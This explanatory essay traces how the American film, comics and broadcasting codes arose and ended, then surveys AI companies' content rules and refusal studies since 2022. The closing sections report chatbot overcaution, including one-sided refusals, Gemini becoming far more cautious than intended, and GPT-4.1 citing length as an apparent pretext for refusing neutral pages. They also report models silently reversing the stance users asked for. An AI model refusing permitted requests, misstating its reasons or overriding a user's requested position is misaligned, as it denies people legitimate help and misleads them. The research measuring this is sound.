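On one view, calling the old codes commercial is misleading, because officials wanted certain content removed and frightened companies into removing it when the Constitution or public opinion prevented a ban. If this is right, we should find that officials pressed for most of the restrictions in the codes.

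| Restriction | Did officials want it? |
|---|---|
| Hollywood's 1927 list of subjects to avoid | Yes. It copied the usual cuts of state and foreign censors. |
| Ban on horror comics, 1954 | Yes. A Senate subcommittee had investigated them. |
| Family viewing hour, 1975 | Yes. The FCC proposed it. |
| Breen's advice against political films | Partly. Foreign governments wanted some of it, but the U.S. Justice Department attacked it in court. |
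| Broadcasting blacklist, 1950s | Partly. Congress was investigating Communists, but private groups and sponsors decided who lost work. |
| Ban on selling radio time for controversy, 1939 | No. The FCC later condemned it. |
| Removal of "gas ovens" from a television play, 1959 | No. The sponsor was a gas association. |
| Advertisers' retreat from violent programmes, 1976–77 | Officials disliked the violence, but parents and doctors organised the boycott threat. |
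| Removal of adult games from online shops, 2025 | No. Campaigners had pressed the payment firms. |

The claim holds for the family hour, where an official chose the subject and suggested the time. It also explains much about when the codes appeared, since industries that had gone years with weak rules or none adopted stronger ones soon after a hearing or a warning.

Government pressure explains much less about what the codes contained. The radio code's drafters had their own reasons for barring stations from selling time for political argument. McNinch had not asked for the ban, and the FCC objected to it six years later. No American official is known to have asked Breen to take Italy out of *Idiot's Delight* or the Comics Code office to obstruct a story about a black astronaut. These restrictions came closer to controlling political viewpoints than the family hour did.

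A defender of the claim could reply that officials don't have to ask. Radio stations needed licences and studios faced censorship boards, so both had reason to guess what the government wanted and provide it. This is plausible for Breen's rejection of films with a villainous senator. But it fits comics less well, because publishers were much freer from legal control. The Supreme Court had struck down a New York law against crime magazines in 1948. It also doesn't explain the radio ban or much of Breen's advice on foreign politics, where the industry tried to guess what the government wanted and still got into trouble with it.

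## How the film, comics and broadcasting codes ended

Threats from officials helped create all three codes, and government antitrust cases later helped end two of them. In film, one case separated the studios from the theatres that had enforced the Production Code. In broadcasting, another led the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) to drop its entire code. The Comics Code faded without a lawsuit, as publishers found other ways to sell comics.

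A code can end when producers bypass the gatekeeper that enforced it and reach their audience another way. The rules may stay in print for years afterwards, but losing the gatekeeper's seal no longer does a producer much harm. A code can also end when an industry replaces its prohibitions with labels, usually ratings that show who the content is suitable for. Or a court or regulator can end a code by forbidding the industry to enforce it or by making enforcement too risky.

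These endings can overlap. Hollywood producers bypassed the Production Code for fifteen years before ratings replaced it. A court can also weaken a code without ruling on it, by removing a danger that gave companies a reason to keep it.

### The studios lose their theatres

The Justice Department sued the film companies in 1938. On 3 May 1948, in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, the Supreme Court held that the companies had illegally fixed admission prices and shut independent competitors out of the best theatres. It sent the question of who should own the theatres back to a lower court, and over the next decade the five largest companies gave up their theatre chains. Loew's, the owner of MGM, was the last to finish, in 1959.

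The ruling changed the interests of the people who had enforced the Code, although it dealt only with trade practices. A studio that owned theatres had a reason to turn away a rival's uncertified film, because the Code protected the studio's own pictures from censors and boycotts. A separate theatre company mainly cared whether the film would sell tickets and whether anyone would picket the building.

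Theatres also needed customers. By the usual estimates, Americans bought about 90 million cinema tickets a week in 1946, 60 million in 1950 and 40 million in 1960. Over the 1950s, the share of households with a television set rose from about 9 percent to almost 90 percent. Television cannot explain much of the drop before 1950, because so few people had a set then. Young families were moving to suburbs with few theatres and had other things to spend money on. But television probably kept many of them from coming back.

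Television also weakened the commercial case for the Code. Families could now watch free entertainment at home, under an NAB code that resembled Hollywood's. A film suitable for everyone had to compete with those programs, while a film about adultery or drug addiction offered something the networks would not show. According to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of the industry in the 1950s, falling attendance pushed studios and independent producers towards more sensational subjects.

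### Burstyn v. Wilson

Hollywood had adopted its rules partly to satisfy government censors, and in 1952 the Supreme Court began to take away the censors' powers. The case concerned *The Miracle*, a short Italian film by Roberto Rossellini about a peasant woman who believes that Saint Joseph has made her pregnant. New York's state censors approved it, and it opened in Manhattan in 1950. The city's licence commissioner then banned it as "a blasphemous affront". A court overturned his ban, but after a Catholic campaign the state's education board, the Regents, withdrew the film's licence.

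The distributor, Joseph Burstyn, took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court and won unanimously. In *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Court held that the First Amendment protects films and that a state could not ban one for being "sacrilegious". This ruling abandoned the Court's 1915 view that films were only a business. But the Court did not abolish censorship, saying that the Constitution does not require "absolute freedom to exhibit every motion picture of every kind".

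Maryland's censorship board asked for fifteen cuts to *The Well* (1951), a drama about racial conflict in a small town, and the film never opened in Baltimore. After *Burstyn*, the Supreme Court rejected a series of vague censorship standards, including "immoral" and "prejudicial to the best interests of the people". In 1961 it still allowed Chicago, by five votes to four, to demand films for inspection before their release. But the number of active boards fell, from seven state and several dozen local boards in the early 1950s to four state and ten local boards by 1965, according to the studios' trade association.

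None of these rulings applied to the Code, which was a private agreement, but they made it less useful because each board that closed reduced the money a studio saved by cutting its films in advance. Congress was still a worry. In 1955 Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee on juvenile delinquency questioned studio heads in Los Angeles and recommended that the industry modernise its code and consult experts on behaviour.

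### Films without a seal

In 1953 the director Otto Preminger and the distributor United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal. The film is a comedy, adapted from a popular play, about a young woman who goes home with an architect she has just met and talks at length about seduction and marriage. She does not sleep with him, and he proposes. Joseph Breen, who still ran the Production Code Administration (PCA), had rejected the film for its "unacceptably light attitude towards seduction, illicit sex, chastity and virginity".

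Nothing immoral happens in the story, so Breen was objecting to its attitude. Bosley Crowther of the *New York Times* thought the story "as moral as a Sunday school book".

United Artists temporarily left the trade association, by then called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), to avoid a fine. The Legion of Decency condemned the film. Three state boards banned it and four approved it. The film historian Tino Balio reports that many theatres would not show it, but that it broke box-office records where it played.

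The film's success showed that a distributor could make money without the seal. Howard Hughes had already done well with *The Outlaw* in 1946, after the association withdrew the film's seal because of its advertising, and the studios still owned their theatres then. The Paramount ruling made it easier to succeed without a seal, but a notorious enough film could do so before the ruling. Hughes's *The French Line* (1954) and Preminger's *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955), about a heroin addict, were also released without seals.

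*The Moon Is Blue* had succeeded without a seal, and by 1956 having one no longer protected a film from the Legion. That year the PCA approved Elia Kazan's *Baby Doll*, about a nineteen-year-old bride who sleeps in a crib. Cardinal Francis Spellman denounced it from the pulpit in New York without having seen it. Lennig recounts that when a theatre in Albany insisted on showing the film, the bishop told Catholics to stay away from the theatre for six months. Kazan later admitted that the attack had hurt and that the film never made a profit, though the historian Gregory Black suggests that it may have failed because it wasn't very good.

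### A looser Code, with politics still inside it

Breen retired in October 1954, and his deputy, Geoffrey Shurlock, took over. Shurlock was an English Protestant who saw his job as protecting the industry from outsiders and lacked Breen's missionary purpose.

Shurlock's approval of *Tea and Sympathy* shows how far the PCA was now willing to compromise. In Robert Anderson's play, schoolboys torment a classmate they think is gay, and a teacher's wife sleeps with him to restore his confidence. The Code prohibited any hint of homosexuality and required films to treat adultery as wrong. In 1953 Shurlock and a colleague saw the play in New York and told many people in Hollywood that they could not see how to film it. In August 1955 he approved a script for MGM anyway. The script dropped the word "queer" and the wife's realisation that her husband was attracted to boys, and it included a letter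 explaining that the affair had been a mistake. The historian Jerold Simmons suspects that Shurlock compromised because other producers were releasing films without seals and he feared losing more authority. The timing supports this, since Preminger's plans for *The Man with the Golden Arm* were public by then.

On 11 December 1956 the MPAA amended the Code to match. It allowed films to deal with abortion, childbirth and drug addiction, within limits, and dropped the ban on sexual relationships between black and white people. The ban on homosexuality stayed, and the language on brutality became stricter, which pleased Kefauver. Thomas Pryor of the *New York Times* doubted that audiences would notice the changes, because the PCA had been reading the old text more and more liberally for years.

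The PCA did not relax as quickly about politics. In 1950, after someone called the comedy *Born Yesterday* a Marxist satire, an MPAA spokesman announced that the PCA would refuse any film hostile "to the purposes of our democracy". Breen was also quietly recommending changes to scripts he thought sounded anti-capitalist.

MGM ran into the same caution in 1955 with *Trial*, in which a Communist lawyer exploits the case of a Hispanic boy accused of murder. The script also criticised a state committee whose chairman hunted Communists to make himself famous. Jack Vizzard, Shurlock's deputy, wrote that the project raised a "policy problem" as well as Code problems. He worried that people might mistake an anti-Communist story for Communist propaganda, and he disliked its plea for kindness towards former party members. He concluded that the PCA would deny *Trial* a seal until the MPAA's president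 settled the policy question.

The association had separated advice from enforcement in 1939, under the threat of the antitrust suit, and here Vizzard combined them again. He was also objecting to a viewpoint, since he did not object to films that simply attacked Communists. A code can therefore loosen on sex while its staff remain strict about politics, as long as they fear the political climate more than the moral one.

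### From exceptions to ratings

In 1959 *Look* magazine reported that producers evaded the Code while claiming to uphold it, and that the industry kept it only as a buffer against "more troublesome" censorship. Shurlock told the magazine that he could approve any subject except homosexuality, as long as the story framed the subject as a moral conflict.

The obvious alternative was to classify films by age, as Britain and France did. Theatre owners resisted, calling classification censorship, but *Variety* thought their real reason was "loss of revenue", because teenagers bought more tickets than their parents. The MPAA studied the idea that autumn and did nothing. Meanwhile, the Legion of Decency had improved its own classification in 1957 by adding a category for films acceptable only for adults, so it no longer had to object to every serious film unsuitable for a fourteen-year-old.

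In the 1960s the MPAA began making exceptions. Shurlock refused a seal to *The Pawnbroker* (1965), Sidney Lumet's drama about a Holocaust survivor in Harlem, because it showed women's bare breasts, which the Code did not allow. The MPAA's appeal board called the film a special case and granted it a seal on the condition that the film-makers shorten the scenes.

*Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* (1966) was adapted from a prestigious play, had stars in its cast and contained a great deal of swearing. It also got its seal by exemption. Warner Bros. agreed to require theatres by contract to keep out anyone under 18 who came without a parent, which amounted to an age rating for one film. Later that year the MPAA, under its new president, Jack Valenti, replaced the Code with a much shorter version and began labelling some films as suggested for mature audiences.

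MGM then released a film without Code approval, as United Artists had done in 1953. Shurlock would not approve Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blow-Up* (1966) because of its nudity and sex, and Antonioni would not cut it. MGM released it through a subsidiary that did not belong to the MPAA, and it was a hit. United Artists had left the association over its film, a light comedy, but MGM, long one of the association's most powerful members, defied the Code without resigning.

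The final push came from two Supreme Court decisions on 22 April 1968. In *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold a sixteen-year-old two magazines that contained pictures of nude women but were legal to sell to adults. States could therefore restrict what children saw more tightly than what adults saw. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the Court struck down a city ordinance that classified films as unsuitable for people under 16, but only because its standards were too vague. Cities could still pass ordinances with clearer standards. The studios faced the prospect of dozens of local rating systems, as they had once faced dozens of censorship boards.

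The MPAA's ratings took effect on 1 November 1968, with the theatre owners' cooperation. G films were for everyone. M films were for mature audiences, but parents could decide whether their children saw them. Children under 16 could see R films only with a parent or guardian, and could not see X films at all. The PCA became the Code and Rating Administration. A producer who didn't want to submit a film could release it with an X.

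The Paramount ruling and falling attendance did most to make the Code unenforceable. The ruling freed theatres to show what they liked, and the loss of audiences gave producers a reason to offer them films that broke the Code. *Burstyn* made it safer to defy the Code. By the 1950s the studios no longer had a common interest in turning provocative films away. Popular accounts tend to credit bolder films and more liberal audiences, and audiences had certainly changed, but adults had bought tickets to provocative films in 1932 too. The 1968 decisions did more than any film to bring about the ratings. Valenti had already gone halfway with his label for mature audiences, but theatre owners had blocked a full system for years, and the threat of local laws gave them a reason to accept one.

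### The Spider-Man drug story

In the best-known account of the Comics Code's decline, Marvel forced the code to change by breaking it. The company published a Spider-Man story about drug abuse without the code's seal, in three issues dated May to July 1971. Stan Lee, Marvel's editor, often told how the company had defied the censors. Suhadolnik (2025), in *The Comics Code Authority*, attributes the revisions of 1971 and 1989 to pressure from publishers, "particularly Marvel Comics".

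The files of the Comics Magazine Association of America (CMAA), which Nyberg used for her history, give a different order of events. Marvel first asked the association for permission. The association refused, but the request led it to review the Code. The publishers drafted revisions in December 1970 and agreed that these would take effect on 1 February 1971, months before the cover dates on the Spider-Man issues. On the same day, the association called a special meeting to reprimand Marvel. Charles Goodman, representing Marvel, promised that after the three issues the company would not publish any comic without the seal.

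Marvel therefore started the revision by asking a question, and the new Code was in force before readers saw the story. After the dispute, the association added a section on how to depict drugs, which was the one part of the text that Marvel's defiance affected. Marvel would not have needed to give its promise if it had beaten the Code.

The refusal shows how a rule against a subject can block even a message that nearly every parent and official in the country would have welcomed, since Lee's story showed drugs harming people. Wholesalers had refused William Gaines's unapproved comics in 1955, but they evidently handled these three issues, so by 1971 a large publisher could at least occasionally sell through them without a seal.

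The 1971 Code loosened the rules on crime and sex and allowed horror again, though not the words "horror" or "terror" in a title. It also let writers show a corrupt policeman or judge, provided the story treated the case as exceptional and the culprit was punished. This slightly relaxed the 1954 rule against disrespect for authority. Nyberg considers the revision a lost opportunity because it still treated comics as a medium for children.

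### Comics shops and the slow exit

Specialist shops weakened the Code more than Spider-Man did. From the 1970s, new distributors bypassed the wholesalers and filled orders directly for shops that sold mainly comics. Unlike newsstands, these shops usually could not return unsold copies, so their owners chose each title to suit their customers. Many of those customers were adults, and neither the shops nor their distributors cared about the seal.

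A publisher could now survive on sales through these shops alone, and new companies formed to do this, some of them publishing comics for adults. The CMAA had shrunk to four active members: Archie, Marvel, Harvey and DC.

Competition from the newcomers prompted the members to consider another revision in 1982, when the association had also nearly run out of printed copies of the 1971 Code. They rejected a consultant's draft and didn't finish until 1989. Archie and Gladstone, which published Disney comics, wanted to keep the 1971 text, and Marvel was willing to keep it. Harvey wanted a new code but warned against "meaningless liberalization". DC called the old Code an embarrassment that hindered its writers and artists, and said it might drop the seal.

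DC's threat was credible because it could sell comics without the seal in specialist shops, and DC got most of what it wanted. The association published only broad principles and kept the specific rules in confidential guidelines. DC could then point to a modern code, while editors at other companies could still look up what to avoid.

The members soon had less reason to care about the code. General shops were giving up comics, and the members set up separate lines for specialist shops, which they published without review. Marvel left in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. By 2011 only DC and Archie still printed the seal. DC announced that January that it would stop, and Archie followed.

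The Comics Code ended because most of the market bypassed it, and ratings arrived only after that. No court ruled against the code, and no single publisher ended it.

### The case against the broadcasters' advertising rules

In 1978 more than 65 percent of commercial stations still subscribed to the NAB's television code, and those stations accounted for about 85 percent of viewing. On 14 June 1979 the Justice Department sued the NAB under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

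The suit challenged only three sets of advertising rules. One limited the minutes of commercials in each hour. Another limited how often stations could interrupt a programme and how many commercials they could run in a row. The last barred advertisers from promoting two or more unrelated products in a commercial shorter than sixty seconds. The department argued that these rules made advertising time scarce and therefore expensive, and that shoppers ended up paying the added cost. The NAB replied that the rules were voluntary guidelines that protected viewers from too many commercials.

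Judge Harold Greene decided part of the case, *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, on 3 March 1982. Antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves because they almost always harm competition. It judges others by their actual effects, which usually takes a trial. Greene (1982) put the rule on multiple products in the first group. Under that rule, an advertiser who needed only thirty seconds to promote two products had to buy a full minute, which could cost well over $100,000 extra on a popular network show. A large company could afford that, but a small one trying to launch a second product often could not.

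The judge left the other two sets of rules for trial. He reasoned that broadcasting was unusual because airtime was limited and stations had to serve the public interest to keep their licences. Stations might therefore have limited their commercials even without the code, in which case the code would not have raised prices.

That trial never took place. The NAB appealed, and in July the two sides proposed a settlement. The NAB would drop all three sets of rules, and the government would not object if the appeals court erased the March ruling. Erasing the ruling would help the NAB because advertisers suing for damages might otherwise have used it as evidence.

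Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the judge to keep the limits on advertising to children. In *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, Greene (1982) sympathised but refused, because only Congress could exempt a good cause from antitrust law. He approved the settlement on 23 November. Edward Fritts, the NAB's president, called it "a sad day for the American public", according to Papers Past's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts*.

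The settlement, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982), cancelled only the listed advertising provisions and barred the NAB from adopting similar ones for ten years. Each station could still limit its own commercials. The judgment did not affect the code's rules on violence, sex, news or fairness, but MacCarthy reports that the NAB abandoned the entire code shortly afterwards.

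### Why the NAB dropped rules nobody had challenged

According to MacCarthy, broadcasters stopped writing codes in the 1980s because the courts had been hostile, broadcasters had come to see themselves as speakers with full First Amendment rights, and the FCC had lost interest in regulating them.

The legal fear had some basis. Greene had treated the code as a binding contract, which could make any enforced rule look like an agreement between competitors. In 1976, the judge in the family viewing hour case had also written that broadcasters had "no right to jointly rule the airwaves". But an appeals court had overturned that decision, and a rule against gratuitous violence does not obviously raise the price of a commercial.

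Later events suggest that antitrust law was partly an excuse. When Senator Paul Simon asked the networks in the 1980s why they had no joint standards on violence, they told him that antitrust law stood in the way. Congress gave them a three-year exemption at the end of 1990, but they held some preliminary meetings in 1991 and agreed on nothing. ABC, CBS and NBC announced joint standards only in December 1992, after a year of alarming reports about television violence. If the law had been the main obstacle, they would have acted sooner. The industry may never have needed the exemption, since the Justice Department said in 1993 that it could go on cooperating without one.

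The NAB most likely dropped the code because it had become more trouble than it was worth, and the 1982 case gave the NAB a respectable reason to do so. The code had led to two lawsuits against the NAB in seven years. It also no longer won much goodwill in Washington, where the FCC under Ronald Reagan wanted fewer rules.

In June 1990 the NAB issued new principles on violence, drugs, indecency and children's programmes. They resembled the old code, except that the NAB promised not to interpret or enforce them.

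### How long the codes outlived their power

The codes lasted for very different lengths of time after companies could safely ignore them. The dates below are approximate because enforcement usually weakened gradually.

| Code | When its enforcement failed | When it ended | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Code | 1953, when *The Moon Is Blue* succeeded without a seal | 1968 | 15 |
| Comics Code | About 1982, when publishers were competing without the seal | 2011 | About 29 |
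| NAB television code | March 1982, when a judge ruled against one of its rules | Soon after November 1982 | About 1 |

Counting from the Paramount ruling would give the Production Code twenty years. Counting from Marvel's departure would give the Comics Code only ten.

The NAB code, the weakest of the three, disappeared fastest, probably because the NAB had come to face possible lawsuits over any joint rule it enforced. Weakness is a less likely explanation, since the code had been weak for thirty years. A code can last for decades after it stops binding anyone if keeping it does its members almost no harm. Film studios and comics publishers lost little by staying in associations whose rules they could get round, and the seals still gave them some protection. Studios could show theirs to Congress, and DC could show its seal to the few general shops that still asked for one.

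How long the codes lasted is a poor measure of how much they restricted. The Production Code kept its name after Breen stopped enforcing it, but in 1965 *The Pawnbroker* received an approval that Breen would never have given.

### Whether control ended or moved

After 1968 a studio no longer needed permission to release a film, but it still needed a rating that theatres and newspapers would accept. At first an X was no disgrace, and *Midnight Cowboy*, released with one in 1969, won the Academy Award for best picture. Pornographers then began using the X, which anyone could apply to a film, and many theatres and newspapers refused X films or their advertisements. In 1972 Stanley Kubrick replaced about thirty seconds of *A Clockwork Orange* to change its rating from X to R. Studios began writing the required rating into directors' contracts, so film-makers kept negotiating over seconds of footage,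 much as they had with Breen.

Under the ratings system, film-makers no longer had to negotiate over a film's moral. Breen had rejected *The Moon Is Blue* for taking chastity lightly, and Shurlock had made *Tea and Sympathy* end with a letter of regret. A ratings board considers what a film shows, so a film that approves of adultery can get the same rating as one that condemns it. This was the largest reduction in viewpoint control in any of the three industries. Some of that control may have remained, because film-makers have complained that raters treat gay sex more severely than comparable straight sex. Anyone could test that complaint by comparing matched scenes, if the board applied its standards openly enough for a fair comparison.

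Comics publishers began controlling content in-house. After 2001 a Marvel editor could still reject a story about a corrupt CIA, but no rule shared with DC required both companies to portray the agency favourably. A writer rejected by one publisher could try another, or an independent.

In broadcasting, the networks' own editors carried on as before, but some of the code's bans lapsed. The Christian Science Monitor's *'We'll be right back, after these many words'* reported in December 1982 that the NAB had also dropped its bans on advertising liquor, firearms and contraceptives, and that stations in Worcester and Chicago had begun running vodka commercials. Public protest cut short a similar campaign on a Boston radio station, and most distillers followed their own trade association's ban on broadcast advertising until 1996.

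Congress took over other parts of the broadcasting code. In 1990 it limited commercials in children's programmes to twelve minutes an hour on weekdays, as the NAB had, and to ten and a half at weekends, one minute more than the NAB had allowed. In 1996 it required new television sets to include a chip that lets parents block programmes, and in 1997 the industry introduced ratings for the chip to read. By then networks had also started putting warnings before violent programmes, as Richard Wiley of the FCC had suggested to them in 1974.

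## How AI companies' restrictions have changed since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without publishing a detailed account of what the model should decline to say, so users learned its limits when it refused their requests. In 2023, people complained that it would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump, according to a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. One pair of requests is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same request differently the second time. Since then, AI companies have published much longer rules, and researchers have run tests with hundreds or thousands of requests.

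Looser rules do not prove looser behaviour, since OpenAI calls its Model Spec partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go".

### OpenAI's rules on controversial topics

OpenAI published the first version of its *Model Spec* in May 2024. On a disputed question, the model should describe the main positions, give the strongest reasoning for each and explain how much support each had. It should not have opinions of its own or try to change anyone's mind. Business customers and users could override these defaults. OpenAI was also open about its concern for its reputation, making "Reflect well on OpenAI" one of the model's three basic objectives.

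In February 2025 OpenAI published a much longer version of its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a line that treats refusing to discuss a topic as an agenda in itself, so a refusal that had once looked like harmless caution could now count as a fault.

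According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, OpenAI also expected the new version to make the model less neutral about facts and have it take clear positions on disinformation. This is sensible when a claim is plainly false, but it gives OpenAI more influence over borderline cases, because the company has to decide which questions the evidence has settled.

OpenAI intended the February text to cover every reason its models should have for refusing. Outsiders can therefore check refusals against the text, and a refusal it doesn't provide for is a mistake by the company's own standard.

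OpenAI may have been adjusting to the new government, since Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and many of his supporters thought chatbots favoured the left. But his order on the neutrality of models bought by federal agencies came five months after the change, so it cannot have caused it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change, because needless refusals annoy customers.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) contains one firm limit on political speech. The model must not write material designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. It may write a speech for a general audience on why Candidate X is the best choice, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

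The limit applies even to people who want the model to persuade them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target. The rule restricts tailoring by any party, so its wording does not restrict viewpoints.

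### Sexual content and the postponed adult mode

The 2024 document was much stricter about sex than about politics. It had a hard rule, rather than a default, against anything unsuitable for a conversation in a professional setting, including erotica, extreme gore and slurs. But OpenAI said at the time that it was exploring whether to allow such material in age-appropriate settings.

OpenAI loosened its Model Spec in February 2025. Sexual content involving minors became the only content prohibited in all circumstances, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version classes erotica and gore as "sensitive content", which the model may produce only in certain contexts, such as education, medicine or history. This still excludes most erotica that people want for its own sake.

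The Decoder reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering going further with a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced one that October. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

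The objections were partly about harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age check also misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. OpenAI had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

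Investors also had commercial worries. TechSpot cites the trouble that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had got into over sexual images, and the lawsuits OpenAI already faced over users' suicides. OpenAI was also turning towards products for businesses. It told the *Financial Times* that it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority.

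In early September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still limited erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI's usage policy contains no general ban on erotica, so ChatGPT can refuse a request for an erotic story even when the request doesn't break the policy.

Altman would not have promised to provide erotica for adults if he had thought it was wrong. The company seems to have kept the restriction because of what might happen if children gained access, and because of how investors, courts and the public might respond.

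OpenAI relaxed its rules for adults while adding new ones for teenagers and people in distress. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October update extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and advised the model against encouraging emotional dependence. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse sexual or violent role-play with them. The August update covered teenagers again, as well as how to handle false premises. The notes mention no change to the rules on adult content in any of the four updates.

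The September 2025 update also replaced plain refusals with what OpenAI calls "safe completion", in which the model withholds the dangerous part of an answer and helps with the rest. In the October document's example, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, and the model declines but offers to explain how engineers approach remote activation in consumer electronics. This is more helpful than a plain refusal, but it makes refusals harder to count.

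### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic narrowed its limits on political content in 2025 but kept its ban on erotica. In January 2026 it published a "constitution" for its Claude models. Under this document, Claude should by default keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, as most professionals do with the public, but be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold.

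In February 2024, the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot drew German soldiers of the 1940s and America's founding fathers as people of several races. It also declined some requests for pictures of white people while fulfilling similar requests for black people. Google stopped it from making any images of people. The company said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended. That August, Google restored images of people for some paying users.

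In March 2024 Google said it was restricting which election questions Gemini would answer, and the chatbot began sending users to Google Search instead. The restriction covered every party, so it was a subject rule, though a very broad one. A year later Gemini was still declining political questions that rival chatbots answered.

xAI has marketed its Grok chatbot since 2023 as willing to answer questions that others reject. Its political troubles have come mainly from changes to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that a company can edit in minutes. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without approval, and removed it. In May, after another change, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.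 In July xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the line.

The February instruction was viewpoint control, because it removed one side's evidence from arguments about two named people. It lasted briefly, and outsiders discovered it because they could get Grok to output its instructions. A similar preference trained into a model's parameters would have been much harder to find.

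xAI has had to tighten its rules on sexual images, TechSpot reports. Users flooded X, Musk's social network, with pictures that Grok had altered to undress people, including some minors, and several places then banned the chatbot.

### Counting refusals

In early 2024, The Future of Free Speech sent 140 requests on contentious subjects to six chatbots, which refused about 40 percent of them. Some refusals were one-sided. None of the chatbots would write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sport, but most would write one supporting it.

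The testers had picked difficult requests by hand, so the 40 percent figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots refused ordinary ones. The one-sided refusals are more informative because the two requests differed only in position. The think tank found some models more open when it updated its work in April 2025.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. Its makers, Yunlang Dai, Emma Lurie and two colleagues, matched 421 social and political topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They sent each page to a model after the words "repeat after me" and recorded whether it complied. Wikipedia's neutral tone made it more likely that a refusal was due to the subject rather than rude or slanted wording.

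In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. On topics that are sensitive in China, the DeepSeek model refused about 31 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.

The difference between the two OpenAI models fits the company's statement that GPT-5 refuses less, but it may have little to do with politics. GPT-4.1 gave the text's length as a reason in 69.8 percent of its refusals. If we leave out refusals that mention length, the difference almost disappears, with GPT-4.1 refusing about 1.2 percent of the time and GPT-5, which rarely mentioned length, about 1.1 percent. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, saying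 it was too long, but it repeated longer articles more than 380 times in their data. Even so, the difference between the models is weak evidence that OpenAI relaxed its treatment of controversial subjects.

AI Watchman also found two sudden rises in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. In one, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent between 18 August and 1 September 2025. The researchers had aimed for ten pages per topic, so the rise may amount to about four pages, each tried once. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent on 173 of the 3,121 pages over the summer, sometimes repeating them and sometimes refusing. With hundreds of topics tracked, a few are likely to jump by chance. GPT-5 showed no such rise.

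The evidence for the second rise is stronger. In early September GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose about a week later. Texas was then passing a law that let people sue distributors of abortion pills. The researchers ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control page about skilled workers, so chance does not explain its refusals on abortion. But the researchers had no repeated runs from before the rise, so it is harder to say how much had changed.

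GPT-4.1 also refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, which a company trying to please opponents of abortion would hardly want. The refusals look more like clumsy caution about the subject than support for one side, and GPT-5's explanations mentioned medical instructions and dosages. However, the test cannot settle the matter because it only asks a model to copy neutral text, not to argue for a position.

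### Posts that argued the opposite

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested whether AI models would argue both sides of a question, in a chapter of the 2025 report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They sampled 50 headlines collected in June 2025 from 30 popular American news sources across the political spectrum, and had AI models turn them into 264 questions, such as whether Congress should preserve funding for public broadcasting. They then asked four models to answer each question once with yes and once with no, and to write a social media post arguing each side, for a total of 1,056 responses per model.

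No model refused any request, and the direct answers took the requested side more than 90 percent of the time. But when the researchers asked for a post arguing "no", OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 each argued "yes" 22 percent of the time. When they asked for a post arguing "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" 11 percent of the time and V3 13 percent. The other two models switched sides much less often. When asked for "no" posts, Grok 4 argued "yes" 6 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 3 percent.

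In stance redirection, a model reverses the position a post was meant to take. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each did this to three of the five posts that should have opposed public broadcasting funding. GPT-4o also reversed four of five posts arguing against free-speech principles. DeepSeek turned a post accusing China of destabilising the Middle East into a defence of Chinese policy.

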